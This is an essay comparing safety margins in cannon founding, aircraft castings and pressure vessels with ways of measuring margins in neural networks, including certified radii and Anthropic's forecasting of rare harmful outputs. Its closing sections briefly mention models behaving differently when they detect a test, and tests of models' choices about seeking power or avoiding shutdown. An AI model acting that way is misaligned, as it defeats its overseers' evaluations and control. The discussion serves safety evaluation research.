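A smith who shrinks a hoop onto a barrel makes the hoop slightly too small, heats it until it expands enough to slide on, and lets it cool. The hoop then squeezes the barrel, so the metal around the bore starts out in compression. The powder gas has to cancel that compression before it can stretch this metal. The hoop starts out in tension, so the outer metal takes a larger share of the load than it would in a solid barrel.

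In the ideal case, every layer reaches the same stress s at the moment of firing. Along each inch of barrel, the gas pushes the two halves apart with a force of 2ap, and the two walls hold them together with a force of 2(b − a)s. The gun can therefore hold a pressure of s × (k − 1). For a one-calibre wall this is 2s, compared with 0.8s for the same wall in one piece. The limit keeps rising as the wall gets thicker, provided the bore can withstand the squeeze when the gun is at rest.

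Real hoops do less than this because each one is a small thick cylinder that stretches more on the inside than the outside. Longridge calculated that four perfectly fitted rings would achieve about 84% of the ideal. The fit mattered a great deal, though Treadwell, who proposed hooped cannon in the 1850s, thought small errors would be acceptable with wrought iron, because a hoop that was a little too tight would stretch to fit without breaking.

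Treadwell compared two 14-inch guns with walls 14 inches thick, in a calculation that Holley reproduces. It uses an older rule than Lamé's but leads to a similar conclusion. A gun cast in one piece would hold 1,333 atmospheres, while one with seven inches of cast iron under two layers of wrought-iron hoops would hold about 4,260. Treadwell put the pressure needed for a muzzle velocity of 1,600 feet a second at 2,133 atmospheres, so only the hooped gun could fire such a shot safely. Part of the gain came from the hoops' material, since he took wrought iron to be twice as strong as cast. If the hoops were no stronger than the casting, the gun would still hold about 2,630 atmospheres, nearly double the solid gun's limit.

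The Oregon's small iron hoops were also easier to heat and hammer properly than one enormous forging, and a crack in the barrel could not run straight into them. Still, the Oregon is only one gun, and nobody knows how many more rounds it would have fired without the hoops.

### How a thick casting weakens itself

Cast iron shrinks as it cools. In a solid casting that cools from the outside, the outer layer sets first and forms a rigid shell. The hotter metal inside shrinks later, but the shell holds it back. When the whole casting is cold, the inside is in tension and the outside in compression. The founder then bores out the centre, which leaves tension in the metal around the bore, where firing stretches the gun most. In the worst cases, the tension alone cracks the casting.

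Lamé's formula shows what this costs. If cooling leaves a tension t at the bore and the metal breaks at a stress s, the gun bursts when

p = (s − t) × (k² − 1)/(k² + 1)

Suppose the cooling tension in a one-calibre wall uses up a third of the metal's strength. The gun then bursts at a pressure of 0.53s, where s is the metal's full strength. A half-calibre wall without that tension would hold 0.60s with little more than a third of the metal. A thicker casting cools less evenly from surface to centre, which adds tension, so past some point extra metal can make the gun weaker.

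Slow cooling also weakened the metal in the middle of the casting. In castings two or three feet across, Mallet often found a core six to eight inches wide that was so spongy a chisel would sink into it. Boring out the barrel removed the worst of it along most of the gun's length but left poor metal around the powder chamber. In one solid-cast gun that Holley mentions, iron from near the outside had a tensile strength of 44,000 pounds per square inch, and iron from the inside only 31,000.

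Founders who tried to make up for this with stronger iron sometimes made matters worse, because strong iron tends to shrink more, which leaves more tension at the bore. In 1849 the Fort Pitt foundry in Pittsburgh cast an 8-inch gun solid, from iron with a tensile strength of about 27,500 pounds per square inch, and it lasted 85 rounds. After a two-year search for better iron, the foundry cast another in 1851 from iron of nearly 38,000 pounds per square inch, and it lasted 73. A small test bar of the new iron was clearly stronger, but a bar that size cools almost evenly and has very little of the tension of a whole gun.

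### Rodman's paired firings

Thomas Rodman, a US Army ordnance officer, began working on the design of large guns after the *Princeton* explosion, according to HistoryNet. He cast the gun around a hollow core, ran cold water through the core and kept the outside of the mould hot, so that the metal at the bore set first. Each layer further out then shrank onto the layers inside it, much as a hoop does, leaving the bore in compression and the outer metal in tension. In a gun at rest, compression in one part of the wall must balance tension in another, so HistoryNet is wrong to describe the finished barrel as being in compression all the way through.

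Fort Pitt cast the first pair of 8-inch guns on 4 August 1849, one solid and the other hollow by Rodman's method. Workers melted the iron for both at the same time, ran it into a common reservoir and split the stream between the two moulds. They passed water through the hollow casting for 60 hours, using about 30 times the casting's weight in water. Gunners then fired the two guns in turn with equal charges until one burst, and kept firing the other alone. Two more pairs followed in 1851.

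| Pair | Cast solid | Cast hollow and cooled from inside |
|---|---|---|
| 8-inch, 1849 | burst at round 85 | burst at round 251 |
| 8-inch, 1851 | burst at round 73 | unbroken after 1,500 rounds |
| 10-inch, 1851 | burst at round 20 | burst at round 249 |

Sources disagree about whether the first hollow-cast gun burst. According to HistoryNet, it was still in working order when the test ended after round 251, and none of Rodman's guns failed. Holley, summarizing the official reports of 1856, states that it burst at round 251 and that the hollow-cast 10-inch gun also burst. The official record is the better authority, and it still shows Rodman's hollow-cast guns lasting roughly 3, at least 20 and 12 times as long as the solid-cast guns they were paired with.

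This is strong evidence because the guns in each pair shared the same iron, powder and firing schedule. But there were only three pairs, and the solid-cast guns may have been at a particular disadvantage. The 8-inch guns were tested about a month after casting and the 10-inch guns about seven weeks after, and engineers of the time believed that cooling stresses eased with age. Of two similar guns that the Army had stored for six years, one lasted 800 rounds and the other had still not burst after 2,582. The stored guns were made of weaker iron on average, which shrinks less, so age may not explain the whole difference. If age explains much of it, the trials exaggerated how badly a solid-cast gun would perform after years in a fort.

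The hollow 10-inch gun also gives some evidence of why the method worked. Its mould did not fit the usual arrangement, so the founders packed sand around it and lit no fire. They expected the sand to hold the heat in, but it carried the heat away. When the gun burst, its wall had fissures between the inner and outer parts, and their position indicated that about seven-tenths of the heat had escaped through the outside. The founders blamed this heat loss for the gun not lasting as long as the 8-inch gun of the same year. That fits Rodman's theory, although the larger gun also fired a much heavier charge and ball.

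Holley therefore doubted that Rodman's process ever produced the ideal pattern of stress. To produce it, the founder would have had to keep the mould as hot as molten iron until the heat had left through the bore. In practice the metal cooled from both sides, and the middle of the wall shrank last. Even so, cooling from two sides causes less stress than cooling a solid mass from one. Holley reckoned that the stresses in the 16½-inch wall of a hollow-cast 15-inch gun were about the same as those in a solid-cast gun only 16½ inches in diameter.

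Later results mostly favoured hollow casting. The Navy's experimental solid-cast 13-inch guns all burst during a 500-round test. One hollow-cast gun of that size fired 700 rounds, while another burst at round 178, after most of its shots had used a heavier charge and unusually fine powder. But several 11-inch guns designed by the naval officer John Dahlgren, which founders cast solid and oversized and then turned down on a lathe, lasted between 1,500 and 2,000 rounds.

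Apparently similar guns still varied widely in how long they lasted. When a gun from the West Point Foundry failed at round 169, its maker rejected the iron as unsuitable for heavy guns. Yet two 10-inch guns cast from the rejected iron each fired more than 3,400 rounds without breaking, though no test of the metal had given any reason to expect it.

By 1863 the US Army required contractors to supply a trial gun that could survive 1,000 rounds with service charges, a far longer test than the Peacemaker's. The trial could expose a bad design or a bad batch of iron, but not a cavity in one individual gun. Wall thickness hardly changed relative to the bore. In 1864 Fort Pitt used Rodman's method to cast a 20-inch gun that measured 64 inches across at its widest. Its wall was 1.1 calibres thick, slightly less than the 1.14 that Armstrong had specified for British iron guns in the 1730s.

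## Aircraft castings and welded vessels: margins set by how much was inspected

The Board of Ordnance applied the same wall-thickness rules to every founder, regardless of how much its inspectors could find out about the castings. Under modern engineering codes, a manufacturer who inspects an aircraft casting or a welded seam less thoroughly must usually make the part stronger, by an amount the codes specify.

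Airliner designers start from the limit load, the highest load they expect a part to meet in service, and US rules require them to multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5. Section 25.619 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) adds another multiplier for any part whose strength is uncertain, is likely to deteriorate before the part is normally replaced, or varies appreciably because of uncertainties in manufacturing or inspection. For cast parts, this multiplier is the casting factor. A cast fitting with a limit load of 100 kilonewtons must withstand 150 kilonewtons if its casting factor is 1.0, and 300 if it is 2.0.

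Under the same rules, designers must normally assume a strength that they can be 95% confident at least 99% of the material will reach. The 99% drops to 90% where other parts would take over the load if one failed. A manufacturer may assume a higher strength if it tests a specimen from each item before use and the item reaches that strength.

### What each inspection is worth

*Casting factors* (2024), section 25.621 of the Code of Federal Regulations, treats a casting as critical if its failure could prevent the airliner from flying on and landing safely, or could seriously injure someone on board. *Casting Factors* (2014), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide, gives control-surface hinges, seat-belt supports and pressurised doors as possible examples. For both critical and noncritical castings, the designer chooses a factor and must then carry out the inspections and tests that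 go with it.

| Casting factor | Non-critical casting | Critical casting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Visual inspection of the whole surface | As for 1.5 |
| 1.5 | Visual inspection and liquid penetrant | Visual inspection, penetrant and X-rays; load test on one casting |
| 1.25 | Visual inspection, penetrant and X-rays | Visual inspection, penetrant and X-rays; load tests on three castings |
| 1.0 | The same inspections, strength tests on samples of the metal and load tests on three castings; or the requirements for a critical casting | Visual inspection, penetrant and X-rays; load test on one casting; proof that the metal varies no more than wrought metal |

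Liquid penetrant is a dye that seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible after the inspector wipes the part clean, much as water did in the bores at Woolwich. The X-rays need to cover only the internal areas that matter to the part's strength or are likely to have defects. Inspectors may use another method if it works equally well.

For non-critical castings, the scale makes the founders' instinct a written rule. A manufacturer with no X-ray equipment can use a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.25, which means 20% more metal in a simple bar under tension. A manufacturer that inspects only the surface by eye needs 60% more metal than one that also uses penetrant and X-rays. With an approved quality-control procedure, a manufacturer may limit the penetrant and X-ray inspections to a sample from each batch.

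### Why extra metal cannot replace X-rays in a critical casting

Manufacturers must X-ray every critical casting, whatever its factor. Raising the factor from 1.25 to 1.5 reduces the number of load tests from three to one, but even a factor of 3 would not remove any of the inspections.

The rule gives no reason for this, but the most likely one is that extra thickness does little for a part that a flaw has left with almost no strength. Load tests on a few castings would probably miss such a part. If one casting in a hundred had a serious void, a test of three would include a bad one only about 3% of the time. The load tests show that the design is strong enough, and the X-rays check individual castings.

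X-rays miss small voids. The smallest flaw they can show depends on the size of the part, the equipment and the inspector's skill. The working group that drafted the current rule nevertheless concluded, in the FAA's *Task 8* (1998), that a flaw too small to detect would not reduce a critical casting's strength below the certified level. The FAA's guide suggests load-testing castings whose defects, found by eye or by X-ray, are just within the limits for acceptance. If those castings hold, the manufacturer has some evidence that the limits are strict enough.

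An AI rule of this kind would forbid developers from making up for missing inspection with a wider margin. To write one, regulators would need a method of inspecting models and an understanding of what it could miss. Engineers can estimate how large a void an X-ray might miss and how much that void would weaken the part. Interpretability researchers cannot yet make comparable estimates for a harmful tendency in a model. An aircraft manufacturer that cannot inspect a casting well enough can also machine the part from wrought metal instead, but AI developers have no similarly well-understood alternative for building a model with the same abilities.

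Having a backup does not exempt a casting from the rule either. Before 1978, designers could treat two castings as non-critical if they did the same job and either could carry the load alone. The FAA then began requiring designers to consider damage in several places at once. The working group therefore redefined a critical casting as one whose failure "could", rather than "would", prevent safe flight.

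Glider manufacturers have more freedom. The British sailplane rule, the Civil Aviation Authority's *CS 22.621 Casting factors*, sets a factor of 2.0 for castings that pass a visual inspection and whose design has passed at least one load test. Manufacturers may reduce this to 1.25 if they test at least three samples and X-ray those and every production casting. The rule makes no exception for critical castings, so a manufacturer can use extra metal in place of X-rays even in a part that holds the wing on. The authority gives no reason for this in the rule, but it may be because a glider carries only one or two people and a small manufacturer would find X-ray inspection harder to afford.

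### How the minimum fell from 2.0 to 1.0

An early US manual required a casting factor of at least 2.0 for castings in an aircraft's main structure, and officials could still refuse any they thought unsuitable. By 1964 the minimum for critical castings was 1.25. It stayed there until 2014, when the FAA allowed 1.0.

The FAA's reasons, set out in *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* (2013), were that foundries could now make much better castings and that US rules should match Europe's. The working group had also complained that the old factor often made castings so heavy that manufacturers turned to more expensive forged or machined parts. EASA, the European aviation regulator, went further in its *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 8-2004* (2004), saying that strict factors had effectively kept castings out of aircraft structures. It expected manufacturers to use more castings under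 the new rule, with no loss of safety. It based this on the new castings' similarity to wrought metal and cited no record of how long such castings had lasted in service.

A foundry has to do a great deal of work to earn a factor of 1.0. The FAA's guide describes one acceptable way:

- The foundry makes test castings from at least ten separate melts, inspects them and cuts them up to measure their strength. A scatter of no more than 3.5% in breaking strength and 4.0% in yield strength, the stress at which metal starts to deform permanently, is usually good enough.
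- Before production of each new part begins, the foundry cuts up at least one trial casting, and then at least one in ten of the first thirty it produces, according to EASA's version of the guidance.
- Every production casting has an extra piece of metal attached, which the foundry removes and tests.
- If the foundry later changes its alloy, its process or the shape of a part, it may have to repeat some or all of this work.

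The lognormal formula gives a rough estimate of how much scatter in strength each factor makes up for. With 10% scatter in load and a target of one failure in 740, a factor of 1.25 makes up for a rise in strength scatter from 3.5% to about 15%. A factor of 1.5 makes up for a rise to about 22%, and a factor of 2.0 for a rise to about 33%. The regulators justified their factors in general terms, by the inconsistency of the casting process, and did not present them as the result of such a calculation.

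One commenter on the 2013 proposal argued that castings had improved, but not enough to justify a factor below 1.25. The commenter asked the FAA either to drop the 1.0 option or to make foundries account for the effect of defects on fatigue as well as on strength. In its reply (Federal Register, 2014), the FAA said the extra controls would keep castings as safe as before. It agreed that foundries must account for the effect on strength but declined to include fatigue, because casting factors apply only to strength and another rule covers fatigue.

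The commenter had a point, since pores can cause wide scatter in fatigue life, and a foundry can qualify for the 1.0 factor without showing that its castings match wrought metal in fatigue. But the old factor did not address this either, because designers never had to apply it in their fatigue calculations, although the extra metal would have lowered the stress in the part.

### Joint efficiency in welded vessels

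The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler and pressure vessel code that nearly every US state has adopted at least in part. According to ASME's history of the code, a 1905 explosion that killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, was one of the most important accidents that proved the need for boiler laws.

The code gives the wall thickness of a cylindrical vessel as

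t = PR/(SE − 0.6P)

where P is the pressure inside, R the inner radius, S the stress the code allows in the steel and E the joint efficiency, a number that reduces the allowed stress to account for the welded seam. The main part of the formula, t = PR/SE, comes from the same balance of forces as in an ideally hooped gun, with SE as the stress that the walls can bear. The 0.6P adds a little thickness because, as Lamé showed, the stress at the inner surface is higher than the average through the wall.

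The efficiency depends on how much of the seam the manufacturer X-rays. Hexagon's *Joint Efficiency for Longitudinal Seams*, a help page for vessel-design software, calls it "a measure of the inspection quality on the weld seam". The table shows the result for a vessel with a pressure of 2 MPa, an inner radius of 1,000 mm and an allowed stress of 138 MPa.

| X-rays of the seam | Joint efficiency | Wall thickness | Steel per metre of length |
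|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 14.6 mm | about 730 kg |
| Spot checks | 0.85 | 17.2 mm | about 860 kg |
| None | 0.70 | 21.0 mm | about 1,040 kg |

A manufacturer who does not X-ray the seam must make the whole shell 43% thicker, even though only the weld is in doubt. In a vessel with one lengthwise seam, this adds more than 300 kg of steel per metre of weld.

According to Hexagon, the efficiencies of any two seams in a vessel may differ by at most one step. If nobody X-rays the seams that run around the vessel, the lengthwise seam gets an efficiency of at most 0.85, even after a full X-ray. Manufacturers therefore often fully X-ray the lengthwise seams and spot-check the seams around the vessel, which carry less stress, to get the thinnest wall without paying to fully X-ray every seam.

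### The falling margin in the vessel code

The allowed stress S already includes a margin. For many steels it is the tensile strength divided by a design factor, which has fallen from 5 to 4 and then to 3.5. The date of the first reduction is uncertain. In *ASME SEC VIII Div 1 & 2 Allowable stress criteria history*, a thread on an engineers' forum, DK44 dates it to 1980, while another account dates it to the Second World War, when the main aim was to save material. The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) says that ASME lowered the factor from 4 to 3.5 in 1999 because steelmaking, welding, inspection and the understanding of fracture had improved over the previous half century. These reasons fit better with a wartime date for the first reduction.

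If the wartime account is right, ASME first reduced the margin because steel was scarce, and only later because knowledge had improved. The reductions are large compared with the effect of X-raying the seam. Suppose the 138 MPa in the example is the steel's tensile strength divided by 3.5. With a factor of 4, the fully X-rayed vessel would need a wall of 16.7 mm instead of 14.6 mm. With a factor of 5, it would need 21.0 mm, the same as a modern vessel with an un-X-rayed seam.

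The 1999 change also lowered the pressure of the proof test, in which the manufacturer fills the vessel with pressurized water, from 1.5 to 1.3 times the design pressure. Because the vessel's wall was now thinner, the test still stressed the steel to about 37% of its tensile strength, but it exceeded the pressure in service by less than before.

The code allows smaller factors where it requires more analysis or checking. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a factor of 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers. The code requires fewer quality checks on heating boilers, so their designers must use more metal, even though a reactor failure could do far more harm. ASME (1969), explaining an alternative set of rules based on detailed stress analysis, likewise attributed the larger factor in the ordinary rules to a lack of knowledge.

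### Fixed factors or calculated probabilities

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argued in 1961 that engineers should replace safety factors with the probability of failure. Parts with the same factor can fail at very different rates, as the lognormal formula showed. Joint efficiencies have this weakness, because an uninspected seam gets the same 0.70 whether the workshop's welders are careless or almost never leave a flaw. A calculated probability would reflect the better workshop's record. The 1.0 casting factor already works similarly, since a foundry qualifies for it by measuring how much its own metal varies.

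The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defends fixed factors in *Safe Design* (2006), which lists five things they guard against: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, a faulty theory of how the part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities, though they rarely have enough data on the extreme cases that cause failures. The other three are possible errors in the calculation or the ideas behind it, and Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for its own chance of being wrong.

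Suppose an analysis puts a part's chance of failure at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis has missed something important, in which case the part has a one in ten chance of failing. The overall chance of failure is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. Almost the whole answer depends on the one in a thousand, and nobody has good grounds for that number. This makes it hard to treat the problem as one more probability calculation and simply include the extra term, as a supporter of probabilistic design might propose.

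Hansson describes a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per expected life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. This argument is persuasive, but it supports adding a second barrier better than it supports a larger safety factor, because lifeboats help whatever sinks the ship, while doubling the hull's strength protects against only some causes of sinking.

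A safety factor has the same limitation when the cause of failure is unknown. Hansson notes that engineers usually choose a factor with a particular kind of failure in mind, such as permanent bending or fatigue. Extra metal may also protect against an unforeseen cause, but only if that cause raises the stress or lowers the strength, and only if the extra metal does no harm. In the Peacemaker, the extra metal made bad welds more likely.

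In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles that safety engineers use and sorted them into four groups. Only one group consists of safety reserves, which include safety factors. The other three are designs that remove a hazard, designs that fail safely, and procedural safeguards. They argue that some of these methods make more sense when we distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not.

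Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers need both approaches. Probabilistic analysis helps engineers decide which dangers to tackle first and compare the effects of safety measures, but in most applications the uncertainties are too great for it to give an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. Clausen and Cantwell (2007) compare such factors in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* to a driver's habit of staying three seconds behind the car in front, a simple rule that works without complete information.

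Engineers trust a fixed safety factor largely because of the parts they have already built with it. Even with that record, they have reduced their factors gradually and kept a general margin for the parts they inspect best. A casting that qualifies for a casting factor of 1.0 must still withstand 1.5 times its limit load, and a vessel whose seams are fully X-rayed must still meet the design factor of 3.5.

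## Measuring a margin in a trained network: certified radius and failure forecasts

Cannon founders and boilermakers could measure their margins in pressure or stress. Trained neural networks have no such common scale, so anyone who wants a margin must first choose what to measure. Anthropic has used training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, but this is of little help in predicting what the model will do with a particular input. Two other measures are more closely tied to behaviour. A certified radius is a distance within which no change to an input can alter a classifier's answer, as established by proof. A failure forecast estimates how many times a model can be used before it does something harmful, with the number of uses as the load.

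### Why a heavy test does not cover lighter ones

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before language models. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme because he thought nobody could ever trust its software. His paper *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explained that continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products, so a small change in input always causes a correspondingly small change in output. An engineer who keeps every part within its normal range can therefore rule out surprises between the points tested. But one altered digit can send a program down a different path. Engineers could test older switching machines in every possible state because those machines had few states, and they can test computer chips because a chip repeats the same small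 circuits many times. Large programs have far too many states to test this way and very little repetition.

Proof tests therefore lose most of their value. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because an identifiable stress becomes too great. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes engineers who simulated a design for car electronics and found that the air bags would go off if the driver pressed the brake with the radio on while a rear window was moving. Thousands of tests at maximum braking could have missed this fault.

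Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher, compared software with early steam engines in an article reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt ran his engines at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and opposed higher pressures as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and many boilers exploded. Makers added safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler. Watt's engines had not required that understanding because low pressure put less strain on a boiler, whatever its flaws.

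Software has no pressure that engineers can lower, so Leveson recommended keeping programs simple instead. One example was a Canadian program for shutting down a nuclear reactor, which had about 6,000 lines, few enough for engineers to check with mathematical methods as well as tests. The equivalent program for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines, which Leveson considered too many for such methods.

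Discontinuity alone does not make software unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements, although the industry checks this mainly by code review, analysis and testing. The software-related accidents came from requirements that had missed a hazard. But they add that these checks depend on understanding how a program works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for learned behaviour. AI developers therefore mostly cannot make up for weak tests by inspecting the code, as aircraft engineers could.

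### How randomised smoothing works

Image classifiers are in one respect easier to deal with than ordinary programs. A classifier gives each possible label a score, and the scores do change continuously as the pixels change. In places, however, they change so steeply that an invisible alteration turns a school bus into an ostrich. Randomised smoothing evens out these steep places by taking a vote among many noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the result can withstand. The procedure has four steps:

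1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and count the labels. The most common label becomes the answer.
3. From the counts, work out pA, a cautious low estimate of the winning label's true share of the vote, and pB, a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's.
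4. Calculate the certified radius, R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.33 for 0.99. Engineers use the same unit for the reliability index.

To derive the formula, suppose an attacker changes the image by a distance r. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance, or r/s standard deviations. In the worst case, the cloud moves straight out of the winning label's region and into the runner-up's. The winner's share, measured in standard deviations, then falls by r/s, and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The winner stays ahead until 2r/s equals the original gap between the two shares. Solving for r gives R.

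If s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the gap is 4.65 standard deviations and R is about 1.16. R is a distance, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, with each pixel value running from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to a distance of 1.16 could switch one colour in one pixel from zero to full brightness. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 values, the same distance changes each value by 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

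More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers pA. Adding more copies increases the radius slowly. If the classifier gives all of 100,000 copies the same label, pA is at least about 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 1.9 when s = 0.5. Ten million unanimous copies would raise it to about 2.4. Because the vote shares come from a sample, the guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, but the developer can make the chance of error very small.

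### What the certified radius leaves out

The certificate covers every change within its radius, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the network perfectly. This makes it the closest thing in machine learning to the thickness of a gun's wall. Cohen and colleagues tested the certificate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their classifier was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of the images. Later researchers combined smoothing with other kinds of training to get larger radii and adapted it to differently shaped regions, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), while others proved limits on what smoothing can do.

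A certificate shows that a classifier's answer will not change, but the answer may still be wrong. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would have an unlimited radius. Each certificate also covers only one image, so a developer cannot certify pictures that users have not yet taken. Many ordinary changes are also far larger than the radius. The National Academies describe stickers that fooled vision systems in the real world, and a sticker greatly alters thousands of pixels.

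The same 2025 report concludes that formal certification methods cover very restricted kinds of attack and do not scale to large, deep networks, so developers have to rely on testing. Smoothing scales better than most of these methods because it only requires running the network, though it must do so thousands of times for each answer.

Language models add a further difficulty, because text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. Adding the word "not" is about the smallest edit possible, but it can reverse the meaning of an instruction. Small edits to text often should change the model's answer, unlike small changes to a photograph of a bus. A certificate could instead count changed words and guarantee, for example, that a filter would still catch a harmful request after an attacker added up to 20 words. This would help against attacks that append strings of nonsense, but an attacker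 could rewrite the whole request. A radius wide enough to cover every rewriting would also include harmless requests that should get a different answer.

Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposed another way to rule out surprises. The developer takes two neighbouring training examples and calculates how far the network's output between them can depart from a straight line joining its outputs at those examples. A small departure would give a network some of the predictability that Parnas saw in traditional engineering. Dietterich warned that the available methods may not scale. The check is also difficult to apply to text, because it is hard to say what lies halfway between two sentences. Outside narrow applications, general-purpose AI also has no defined operating domain to check.

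In 2025, certification had not scaled to networks as large as the leading language models. The National Academies and Dietterich were discussing machine learning in general, so they may have missed narrower results for text. Any proof published since would still require a useful measure of the distance between two requests.

### Counting uses as the load

Without a certificate, a developer can test a model on a sample of requests and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate when no failures are seen, which is about 3/n.

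| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but a developer with only the 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out 30,000 failures. That many failures might be acceptable if each is a rude reply, but not if each is a working recipe for a weapon.

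The same arithmetic applied to the nuclear reactor at Sizewell B. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) reports that the reactor's software-driven protection system originally had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. People doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, and a new analysis of the whole reactor found that once in 1,000 would be enough. Demonstrating the easier target at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free tests, compared with about 46,000 for the original. For critical flight software, the usual target is less than one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

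AI developers can run many tests at once, so they have less trouble running enough tests than justifying the assumption that the tests are a random sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that nobody knows how to measure the "stress" of a software environment well enough to convert results from one setting to another. The National Research Council recalls that guidance software that was dependable in the Ariane 4 rocket failed catastrophically in the Ariane 5, where assumptions about its surroundings no longer held. A language model's users keep finding new uses for it, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in it.

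### Forecasting rare failures

Like proof firing, counting passes and failures does not show how close the passes came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to measure this for language models. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The team called the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability.

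Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that these extremes grow in a regular way. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plot the scores of the ten most dangerous test queries against the logarithm of each query's rarity. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect roughly a straight line. Extending that line forecasts Q(n) for much larger n.

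A straight line on this plot means −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in n. The example below uses invented figures in which it shrinks by a third each time. The developer has tested only 1,000 queries, and the last three rows are forecasts.

| Rarity of the query | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
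| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 15 |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, every answer would probably have been harmless. The forecast still shows that a deployment with a million queries is likely to include at least one query that gets a harmful answer fairly often.

To test the method, the team had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with what happened. To save computation, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword in most experiments. In other experiments, the team gave a model 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job, and asked it multiple-choice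 questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

The comparison method fits a lognormal curve to all the test queries, not just the most dangerous ones. The table gives errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Average error, straight-line method | Average error, lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
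| Share of queries above a danger threshold, from 1,000 tests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The lognormal curve underestimated the danger of the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. This is because it was fitted mostly to ordinary queries, and a slight error in its shape becomes very large at the extremes. Safety factors for castings are sensitive to the assumed curve in the same way.

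The straight-line method is a clear improvement, but its errors are large by engineering standards. Its forecasts for the most dangerous query came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. Many of the worst misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was under 0.02. In a smaller, more realistic experiment that checked whether whole answers contained a key piece of information, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

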